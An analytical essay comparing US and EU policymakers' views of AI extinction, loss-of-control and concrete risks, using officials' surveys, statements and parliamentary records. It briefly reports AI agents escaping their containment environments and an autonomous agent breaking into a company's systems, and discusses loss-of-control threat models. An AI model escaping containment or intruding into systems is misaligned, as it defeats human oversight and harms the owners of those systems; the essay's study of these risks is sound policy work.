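# How seriously US and EU policymakers take extinction risk from AI, and how that shapes regulation

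## What is being compared

The United States and the European Union both make policy on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reported. Two days later, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that she wanted developers of the most capable AI models to slow down, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). These statements were nearly the reverse of a common account, in which US officials fear that AI could wipe out humanity and EU officials fear disinformation and discrimination.

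The common account had some basis. In the summer of 2023 Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, insisted that reality "is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios", as Vanham and Gordon reported in *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (2023). The following January the Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) wrote with some relief that EU regulators had "not been swayed by the alarmism". By then, some members of the US Congress were talking openly about the end of humanity. But one legislator's remark is weak evidence about EU policymakers as a whole, and the account does not distinguish between several dangers, a dozen or so institutions, and different ideas of what taking a danger seriously means.

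### The dangers

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, for example because someone uses it to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people live on but AI systems hold power over them for good. Researchers often ask about both in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll that asked the audience of a talk at Harvard for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A listener who expected subjugation but no deaths could still give a high number.

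Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or very large damage short of extinction. Most US laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) use this term, each with its own threshold. In a 2024 framework quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King warned that terrorists or foreign adversaries might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Such an attack on a single city would be a catastrophe but would not cause human extinction.

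Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever damage follows. It can be brief and local. Help Net Security reported that von der Leyen cited AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, that had escaped the environments their developers built to contain them. It can also lead to the worst outcomes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee in 2023, in testimony that Wasil and Durgin include, that loss of control could come within a few years, once someone gives an AI a goal that implies its own survival. Arguments that AI could cause extinction usually go further and suppose that people lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

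Concrete harms are those already observed, such as disinformation (false content spread to deceive), discrimination, fraud, privacy breaches and job loss. In a BBC interview, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, gave the example of a bank whose AI judges mortgage applicants by race, gender or place of residence, according to Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*.

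These categories overlap, and some popular terms cover nearly all of them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters, used "societal-scale risk" for 18 scenarios in seven classes, from bias and lost privacy to an AI arms race and the end of humanity. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An official worried about discrimination and an official worried about runaway AI can both vote for a text about systemic risk, so readers can't tell from the text alone which worry motivated them.

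### Who makes the policy

The European Commission drafts EU laws and oversees how they are applied. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, amend each draft and must agree on one text before it becomes law. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies can build into many products.

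A Commission president's speech is a statement of intent from the body that proposes EU laws. The EU Treaties, unlike the US Constitution, do not require a State of the Union address, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The speech dates from a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission, and it serves to make the Commission answerable to Parliament. Von der Leyen's promises in the speech bind neither Parliament nor the Council.

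Power over AI is more scattered in the US. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order without Congress's approval, but the next president can cancel the order. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI safety when he returned to office and introduced his own rules only in June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy': Trump dismisses AI danger warnings as a hoax* (2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. The Atlantic Council attributes this to both parties' reluctance to over-regulate the industry, which has left successive administrations relying on voluntary frameworks and sector-by-sector oversight.

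Much then depends on the agencies, and their record is uneven. A 2019 executive order required them to produce plans for regulating AI, but the White House budget office sent out its guidance 15 months late, and most agencies had still not written their plans when Brookings published *The EU and US diverge on AI regulation*. The Department of Commerce gave its AI Safety Institute a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025 and changed its mission from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts. The German Marshall Fund cautions against taking the new name as proof that Washington has stopped caring about safety, because the Trump administration kept some Biden-era policies on high-risk uses of AI, and safety is one of the few AI questions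 on which the two parties have found some agreement.

The states are the fourth source of American policy, and they have become more active, with laws on particular uses of AI and on what developers must disclose. Comparing the AI Act only with the inaction of Congress leaves out these laws and gives the false impression that Americans do not regulate AI. Nor are the views of a few worried senators the position of the US, any more than Benifei's were the position of the EU. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* finds that the two sides began from shared concerns, still borrow each other's instruments, and diverge far less than is commonly thought.

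### Three senses of "seriously"

An official who takes extinction risk seriously may believe that extinction is likely, may rank it above other problems, or may act on it by voting, spending money or restricting a company. Officials often do one of these without the others, although people tend to assume that they go together.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in 2024 remarks reproduced by Wasil and Durgin that as long as thoughtful people worry about the end of humanity, Congress must not ignore it, even if the chance is one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens". People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, since even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify attention. Beyer could argue this without thinking extinction likely or ranking it above fraud or unemployment. A colleague might accept his figure of one in a thousand and still conclude that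 Congress has more pressing business, in which case they would disagree only about priorities.

Governments can also restrict AI without believing that it could cause extinction. While Trump was dismissing talk of AI destroying humanity, he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from doing "potentially bad" things. The boast had some basis. In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic keep its newest Fable model from anyone who was not a US citizen or was outside the country, as Schaefer reported in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026). A government can impose a restriction like that for national security reasons alone, so a strict rule is poor evidence of what the people who wrote it believe about extinction.

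Some policymakers talk about the risk but do little about it. *The current bottleneck is political will* treats political will as a pipeline that each policymaker has to move along. It counts 40 current members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Only about three of them have reached what it calls Level 3. The author, who heads the think tank CeSIA, campaigns for this kind of progress and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly, but the gap between 40 and three is still wide enough to matter.

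Surveys show that people can consider the risk of extinction from AI a priority without thinking extinction is likely. Before the Harvard talk, 93 per cent of the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both of their polls agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, but only 57 per cent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40 per cent or more. At least a third of the 89 therefore wanted reducing the risk to be a global priority but thought that such an outcome would probably not happen. They were volunteers at a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker was Soares, who co-wrote the book. Their answers are not evidence of how officials think, but they do show why a pollster has to ask about likelihood and priority separately.

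Experts' ratings of how severe a risk is can also differ from how much it concerns them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields, then chose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the chosen concerns but twentieth by severity. The researchers suspect that people gave extra weight to risks that were prominent outside their own field, or cared about something the severity scale did not capture. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8 per cent. The five-year window also affects the result, since an expert who thinks extinction is possible in 2045 has no reason to choose it.

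Officials' public statements are an imperfect guide to how seriously they take extinction risk. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their collection shows that concern about AI escaping human control existed in Washington by 2024, but not how common it was. Public statements may also understate concern. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI. The submission named no specific risk because its drafters worried that high officials would dismiss the whole document if it did. If campaigners hold back, some officials presumably do too.

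### The sentence of May 2023

Much of the political argument about extinction goes back to two short texts from the spring of 2023. The earlier, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and in a way that outsiders could verify. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). Such a specific demand is easy to refuse, and Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, refused it that June in his statement *Artificial intelligence* (2023). He wrote, "Now is not the time to press the pause button," and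 argued for regulating quickly instead.

The later text, *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence and contains no demand. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. In it, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" two dangers that threaten whole societies, pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the time Roose (2023) reported on it in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of the three leading AI companies at the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

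Ted Lieu, a serving member of the US House of Representatives, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leader of Meta did.

This sentence became the one politicians cite partly because of its design. The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted each of them to see how many others shared the concern. An official who might have sounded eccentric raising extinction alone could now point to the people building the technology. The comparison also helped, because governments already have ministries, treaties and budgets for pandemics and nuclear weapons. The sentence is also easy to endorse, because it attaches no probability to extinction and proposes no measure against it. In terms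 of the three senses above, a signatory commits only to a ranking, and a loose one, since "alongside" leaves open how AI compares with the other two. The Center for AI Safety was less careful in its press release, whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

Pollsters and campaigners soon began using the sentence. Kestin and Soares note that when the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 US voters in July 2023 whether they agreed with it, 70 per cent did. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers*, by campaigners who brief legislators, recommends the sentence as a talking point.

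Critics see the talk of extinction as an industry strategy. Government documents on AI risk from before 2023, including an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, never listed societal collapse, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Yet by September 2023 von der Leyen was repeating the statement in a speech and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. The timing is suggestive, and company bosses did gain from being the experts whom politicians quoted. But it is less convincing as proof of a strategy, since hundreds of the signatories had no company to protect, and GPT-4, released that March, had given officials their own reasons to think again. The criticism is stronger on the narrower point that a politician can repeat the statement word for word without committing to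 any law.

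## What surveys of officials show

Anonymous surveys avoid part of the problem with public statements, because an official who would never say "extinction" at a hearing can still give a probability in private. Few researchers have managed to run one. No published survey appears to have asked officials in both the US and the EU the same question about extinction, and none appears to have surveyed members of the European Parliament, Commission staff or congressional staff as a group about it. The existing surveys are an American one that asks about extinction and two others, one of them European, that cover related questions.

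The American survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Of those with government experience, almost half had served in the Department of Defense, a third in the Executive Office of the President, and 17 per cent in or for Congress. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, supported the project as a partner, though IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

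In Europe, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi for *Governing rapid technological change*. This method maps disagreement among experts, who answer rounds of questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. Only five of the 22 first-round participants worked for the Commission or the Parliament. The others were eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, and two from industry.

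The third survey is older and covers elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships, with responses collected before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*). It has the best sample of the three but covers extinction the least.

| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Ojanen and colleagues | Hatz and colleagues |
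|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 111 | 22, then 19 | 524, then 504 |
| Dates | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 16 April to 18 June 2024 | Spring 2022 and spring 2023 |
| Recruitment | 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals | 203 invitations by email | Random samples of officials |
| Years in question | Ten years, to 2050, and 50 years | Two decades | 2025 to 2050, and to 2100 |
| Asks about extinction | Yes | No | No |

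### How likely they think it is

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with clusters towards both ends.

The numbers were much lower when the question was about deaths. Asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 per cent of respondents chose a probability of 10 per cent or higher. A summary page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, adds that 40 per cent chose at least 5 per cent. For extinction within the next 50 years, a majority chose less than 1 per cent, even though that question covered about twice as many years. "Less than 1 per cent" includes both one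 in a billion and the one in a thousand that Don Beyer thought enough for Congress to act on.

Most of these practitioners, then, think that people could plausibly lose control of AI soon but that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. Low expectations of AI's capabilities don't explain the second view. The practitioners' median forecasts were 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge in all domains and 2038 for superintelligence. Twenty said superintelligence would never come, too few to account for the majority who put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent.

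Respondents may have had a brief or local loss of control in mind, which would reconcile the two answers. IST's descriptions leave this open. The full report describes only AI operating outside human control, while the summary page adds "with no way to regain it". Even a permanent loss of control could be anything from a minor nuisance to an existential catastrophe. The question format may also have affected the answers. Respondents typed in a number for loss of control but chose from a list of ranges for catastrophe and extinction, and a list that starts below 1 per cent makes a tiny answer easy to give.

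IST's summary page misreports the median probability of 33 per cent as a share of respondents: "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili told the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But at least half of them put the probability at 33 per cent or lower.

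Respondents were divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI. Of those surveyed, 39 per cent were confident, 39 per cent were sceptical and only 5 per cent were very confident. None of the 42 respondents who answered the optional cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Almost half of them said this would depend entirely on how the system was built.

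The European panel rated the size of the risks from AI over the next two decades on a five-point scale. Four of the 22 respondents chose the top point, "extreme", and the average was 3.95, just under "significant". Several wrote that they worried more about near-term and medium-term harms to society than about what Ojanen and colleagues call "the long-term existential risk narrative". Others did worry about existential risk, but both groups gave similar ratings, so a rating of "significant" could reflect either concern.

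Hatz and colleagues asked whether AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 would be positive or negative. This question has the same weakness, because an official could answer "negative" with unemployment, war or extinction in mind. In 2022, 37 per cent of the local officials answered positive and 35 per cent negative, but a year later 22 per cent answered positive and 55 per cent negative. The survey question closest to catastrophe was about great power war. Of the officials, 56 per cent expected AI to increase the chance of such a war between 2025 and 2050, and nearly a quarter said they didn't know, one of the highest rates in the survey.

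### Which dangers they put first

IST asked respondents to rank the top three AI threats to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72 per cent. Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation came next at 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied for third at 39 per cent.

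The last of these is a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. One respondent worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about human skills declining in the meantime. A sudden escape by a rogue system is not among the four leading threats.

A related worry led the ranking of military risks. Some 62 per cent put in their top three the risk that AI will speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can manage. The 42 people who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons mostly feared accidents, such as a rushed officer believing a false warning from an AI system. Few of the officials' leading fears require an AI with aims of its own. The answers suggest that officials can imagine AI contributing to mass death, chiefly through enemies who use it as a weapon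 or people who trust it too much.

Ojanen and colleagues let each member of their European panel choose up to three risks to democratic societies from a list of eight. Concentration of power in AI companies came first with 55 per cent, followed by disinformation with 45 per cent and bias and discrimination with 41 per cent. Job losses and the erosion of citizens' knowledge each drew 32 per cent. Disinformation's second place fits poorly with the common account that it is the European worry, as does the slightly higher share who named it in the American survey, 51 per cent.

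Neither extinction nor loss of control was on that list. The nearest option was "safety and security of advanced AI systems", which five people ticked, as many as ticked privacy and surveillance. The phrase "democratic societies" also favoured answers about elections and power, since extinction does not threaten democracy in particular. In another question in the same round, respondents ranked seven emerging issues by importance, and that list did include misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), grouped with other safety risks of advanced models. This item came fourth, with an average rank of 3.76, compared with 3.38 for the top issue, the chips, energy and water that AI depends on. The gap is small next to the spread of individual answers, and the panel told the researchers that such rankings were hard to fill in.

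One of the five officials commented that talk of safety was "partly reductive" but was also the framework that could make international cooperation possible. An EU policymaker might therefore use the language of safety without being fully convinced by it. If others in Brussels reason the same way, speeches about frontier risk will overstate how worried officials there are in private. The caution of campaigners suggests that other documents understate that worry.

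The American local officials had worries that many readers would associate with Europeans. Asked about 2025 to 2050, 83 per cent expected AI to increase surveillance, 69 per cent expected more misinformation and 64 per cent expected data to become less secure. A majority also expected more political polarisation and a weaker US democracy. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of these questions. None of the 17 effects that Hatz and colleagues asked about was extinction, loss of control or a weapon, so the survey can't show whether local officials would have ranked those lower. It does show that local officials think of harms to their communities, while officials who deal with enemies think of the threats those enemies pose. An official's job may predict how they rank AI risks better than whether they work in the US or Europe.

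### What they would accept and what they want done

IST's most widely advertised result concerns how much risk is tolerable. Respondents gave the highest probability of an AI-caused catastrophe they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Among respondents, 35 per cent put the limit below 1 per cent, 26 per cent put it at 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's estimate of the risk with their own limit and found that 61 per cent had put the risk at or above it.

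The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents this as the view of a majority of national security experts, but the 61 per cent figure covers only the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions. That is 34 people, or 31 per cent of all 111 respondents. About 25 of the 34 chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit they think society should accept. The other nine chose the same range for both, so their estimates may be slightly below their limits. Fewer than half of the 56 therefore clearly think the risk exceeds what society should accept.

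A respondent can be among the 34 and still think catastrophe unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent but would accept less than 1 per cent counts, as does someone who puts it at 50 per cent and would accept 5. The result therefore partly measures how little risk people are willing to accept.

The officials surveyed held moderate views on policy. On speed versus safety in AI development, 38 per cent wanted a balanced approach, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. Only 2 per cent strongly favoured speed. Asked what kind of AI the country should prioritise, 10 per cent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are building. Respondents agreed most on specific prohibitions, with 96 per cent wanting humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons and 61 per cent wanting the US to pursue arms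 control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

The European panel was, if anything, more willing to restrict the technology, despite its lukewarm interest in existential risk. Ojanen and colleagues asked about a future in which safety concerns lead, within a few years, to severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger models. Ten of the 21 people who rated its desirability called it desirable or very desirable, although almost half the panel thought it unlikely to happen. In the second round, 80 per cent disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Concern about the power of a few American companies could explain both answers, even without any belief in extinction risk.

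Among local US officials, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023. The rise was largest among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent, while support among Democrats rose from 75 to 84 per cent. Eighty per cent of officials backed stricter data privacy rules, and 72 per cent favoured regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Democrats were more supportive of most specific policies, even though the two parties largely agreed about what AI would do. In terms of the three senses of seriousness, the parties shared a view of the danger but differed over acting on it. Just over half of the officials (52 per cent) said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

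### How much 22 answers can tell

Ten of the 22 Europeans ticked disinformation, which gives the 45 per cent reported above. Even if the 22 were a random sample of everyone who works on AI policy in Europe, the true share could be far from 45 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of true shares compatible with the result.

Ten of the panel's 22 members counted disinformation among the leading risks, which is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 24 to 68 per cent of Europe's AI policy experts. This range is a 95 per cent confidence interval based on the binomial distribution. If the true share were 24 per cent, a sample of 22 would typically contain only five or six such experts, and would contain ten or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 68 per cent, a sample that size would contain ten or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time.

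The uncertainty is much greater for officials alone. Ojanen and colleagues report the votes of the whole panel together, so readers can't tell how the five officials voted. If two of the five had chosen disinformation as a top risk, the share for officials would be 40 per cent, with an interval from roughly 5 to 85 per cent. That range is too wide to show much about how common the view is among EU officials.

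The order of the risks is just as fragile. Concentration of power drew 12 votes, disinformation 10 and discrimination 9. If two people had ticked disinformation instead of concentration of power, disinformation would have ranked first.

Most comparisons with the American figures fail for the same reason. The safety of advanced AI received five votes, or 23 per cent, with an interval from about 8 to 45 per cent. That range includes the 39 per cent of American practitioners who worried about ceding agency to AI, so the data could not show that Europeans cared less even if the two items had meant the same thing.

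Larger samples reduce the uncertainty only slowly. About 29 of IST's respondents, or 26 per cent, gave a double-digit chance of catastrophe, with an interval from 18 to 35 per cent. The 61 per cent figure represents 34 of 56 people, and its interval, from about 47 to 74 per cent, includes 50 per cent. A pollster would need about 390 randomly chosen officials from each continent to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of ten points, say 45 against 55 per cent. With 22 from each, a survey would usually miss a gap of less than about 40 points.

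All these intervals assume random sampling and account only for chance variation in who is selected. But 181 of the 203 people whom Ojanen and colleagues invited did not answer the first round, and 239 of IST's 350 did not complete its survey. People who spend 30 to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about AI probably care more about AI than colleagues who ignore the invitation, and IST's $150 payment may not have changed that much. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. The foreword to their report says the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased", but even a thousand volunteers recruited through the same networks would only give a narrower interval around the same skewed figure.

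Hatz and colleagues' results are more reliable because CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys local and state officials, drew the samples at random from governments serving more than 1,000 residents. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, but about 600 rated the effect on surveillance, so the margin of error on the 83 per cent figure is roughly three points either way. Officials could still decline to take part, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for state or federal policymakers, or for those of other countries.

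### Why the American and European answers don't match up

Even with enough respondents, the existing questionnaires would measure different things, and they were given at different times. The European panel finished in June 2024, and the American practitioners started answering in April 2026, after almost two years of rapid progress in AI. Local officials' support for regulation rose 18 points in the year around ChatGPT's release, so a gap between the two surveys may reflect their timing more than any difference between Europe and the US.

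Even the 2026 figures may already be out of date. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Mythos 5, midway through IST's fieldwork, so people who responded in July had seen AI developments that those who responded in May had not. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili's warning that the survey closed just before an autonomous AI agent from OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident gave anyone who considered loss of control a theoretical worry on 15 July reason to reconsider by the end of the month.

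The respondents also do different work. IST looked for people with experience in defence, intelligence, diplomacy and weapons, whose careers have trained them to ask what an adversary could do. Ojanen and colleagues invited people with expertise in digital and AI policy, for instance from the Commission department for digital technology. A general and a specialist in platform law would give different answers even within one jurisdiction, so a fair comparison would match the Pentagon with the defence ministries of EU countries, and the Commission's digital officials with American regulators of trade and consumer protection.

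The surveys also differ in wording. IST asked about threats to US national security, and Ojanen and colleagues asked about risks to democratic societies, each with its own list of answers. Surveys of AI researchers show how much such choices matter. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk did not reach the top ten concerns that researchers raised in their own words. Yet when another team asked researchers for a probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, half gave 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. An official could likewise leave extinction unmentioned in one survey and give it a worrying probability in another.

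Polls of Congress have mostly covered topics other than extinction risk. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, 57 per cent wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between the parties, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) contrasts that with support for a single federal mandate. In an April 2026 poll on Capitol Hill, only 11 per cent thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, including 18 per cent of Republicans and 5 per cent of Democrats, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Neither result shows how seriously aides take extinction risk. About 16 of the former and serving officials in IST's survey (17 per cent) had experience in Congress, but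 IST publishes no separate results for them.

The closest thing to a survey of the European Parliament is a study of what members said in public. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed transcripts of hearings held by the Parliament's special committee on AI before the AI Act, looking for members' attitudes to bias, discrimination and regulation. Because Chiappetta chose these subjects in advance, the study can show how members talked about them but not whether members ranked them above extinction.

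## What legislators have said on the record

Legislators speak in debates, question witnesses, write letters and post online, so researchers can study thousands of their statements without a survey. But all of these statements had an audience, and some may reflect the occasion more than the speaker's priorities, as when a member talks about bias because the hearing is about bias.

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Software grouped the speeches by subject, and two people independently sorted them into themes, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025). Talk of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly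 because members had begun to discuss ethics and regulation. In this increased discussion, American members stressed defence, while European members stressed ethical governance.

This supports the common account only loosely, since neither theme is about extinction. A speech on defence might concern Chinese drones, and one on ethical governance might demand a ban on superintelligence. Finding out who has talked about human extinction requires looking at individual members and documents.

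### Congress, member by member

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores every member of Congress on their public statements about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for the statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they take artificial general intelligence, how much they worry about existential risk, and how far competition with China drives their views. The post compares these scores with ratings of how liberal or conservative each member is.

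Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 of the others take AGI seriously. The post names 21, made up of ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

The 21 legislators worry about different things. Seven talk only or mostly about losing a race to China. Six are Republicans, including Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who said that if the US falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The seventh is Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. The other 14 show at least some concern about safety, and ten of them are Democrats, counting the independent Bernie Sanders. Believing that human-level AI is close can therefore lead a legislator to want either slower or faster development.

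The analysis used GPT-4o to score members of Congress on existential risk, with the highest scores meant for those who think AI endangers humanity and not just the US. Most of the top scorers were Democrats. There was also a hint that members at both ends of the political spectrum worry more than moderates do. A reader replied that Congress has few moderates, so any group of its members will include more people from the ends of the spectrum than from the middle.

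Three of the most worried members of Congress have technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Three examples chosen from the most worried members can't establish the author's conclusion that those who know the technology fear it. That would also require knowing how many technically trained members are unworried.

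The list of names is more reliable than the scores because the author checked every quotation in the post against its source, though they found at least one minor mistake in the wider collection. Language models are erratic when rating things on a wide scale. The author reduced this problem by averaging the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability, but still calls the results noisy. The figure of 151 is also less certain, because it counts members for whom one search by one model found little. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 members who have publicly discussed loss of control or AGI, about twice as many as this list, probably because mentioning a subject is a lower bar than taking it seriously.

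A larger problem is that members don't always vote as they talk. One reader, who had recently started working in policy, pointed out that a member can express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to object to. The analysis also describes Congress before the events of 2026, which brought many new voices into the debate.

### What the European Parliament wrote and asked

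Nobody appears to have scored members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in this way, but researchers have studied the Parliament's documents. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the narratives about AI in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that they barely changed, even after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (This CAIS is a German institute for internet research, unconnected with the Center for AI Safety.) Throughout those years, the documents presented AI as something governments could manage, called for coordinated regulation, and focused more on heroes and beneficiaries than on villains.

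For a related conference paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded the setting, characters, plot and other elements of about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the German Bundestag. Her preliminary finding is that both parliaments mostly told "stories of control", in which AI brings problems but policy can solve them. The next most common plot was improvement in the European Parliament and decline in the Bundestag.

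These results are compatible with the surge that Suter and colleagues found, since MEPs could talk about AI far more often while telling the same story about it. But the dangers in that story could have changed even if the plot didn't. A document could replace biased hiring software with runaway AI and still be a story of control. Political groups also negotiate formal parliamentary texts, which tends to remove anything alarming that one group dislikes.

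Chiappetta analysed two of the roughly 30 hearings that the Parliament's special committee on AI held, one on data in September 2021 and one on bias that November. She sorted the 42 statements MEPs made there using 11 codes, grouped under the themes of risk, bias and regulation. Nearly all the members agreed that AI can discriminate. Elena Kountoura of The Left said that the opacity of some systems makes bias hard to detect. Kosma Złotowski, from the conservative ECR group, disagreed. He asked whether a decision based on objective data could be discriminatory at all, and suggested that overriding it might amount to manipulating the technology for political ends.

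Chiappetta reports that bias was not a priority for the committee at first. Members gave it its own hearing after experts pressed the point. Bias, which many people regard as a typically European concern, thus reached the agenda much as extinction later did in Washington, through outside technical experts.

She also criticises some members for treating AI as sentient. One of her examples is Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right ID group, who asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so produce a bias of artificial origin. His question does not imply sentience, since machine learning systems do work out their own criteria from data. A system that acts on criteria nobody chose is a small-scale version of the misalignment that worries researchers today, so Lebreton came closer to the subject of loss of control than she acknowledges.

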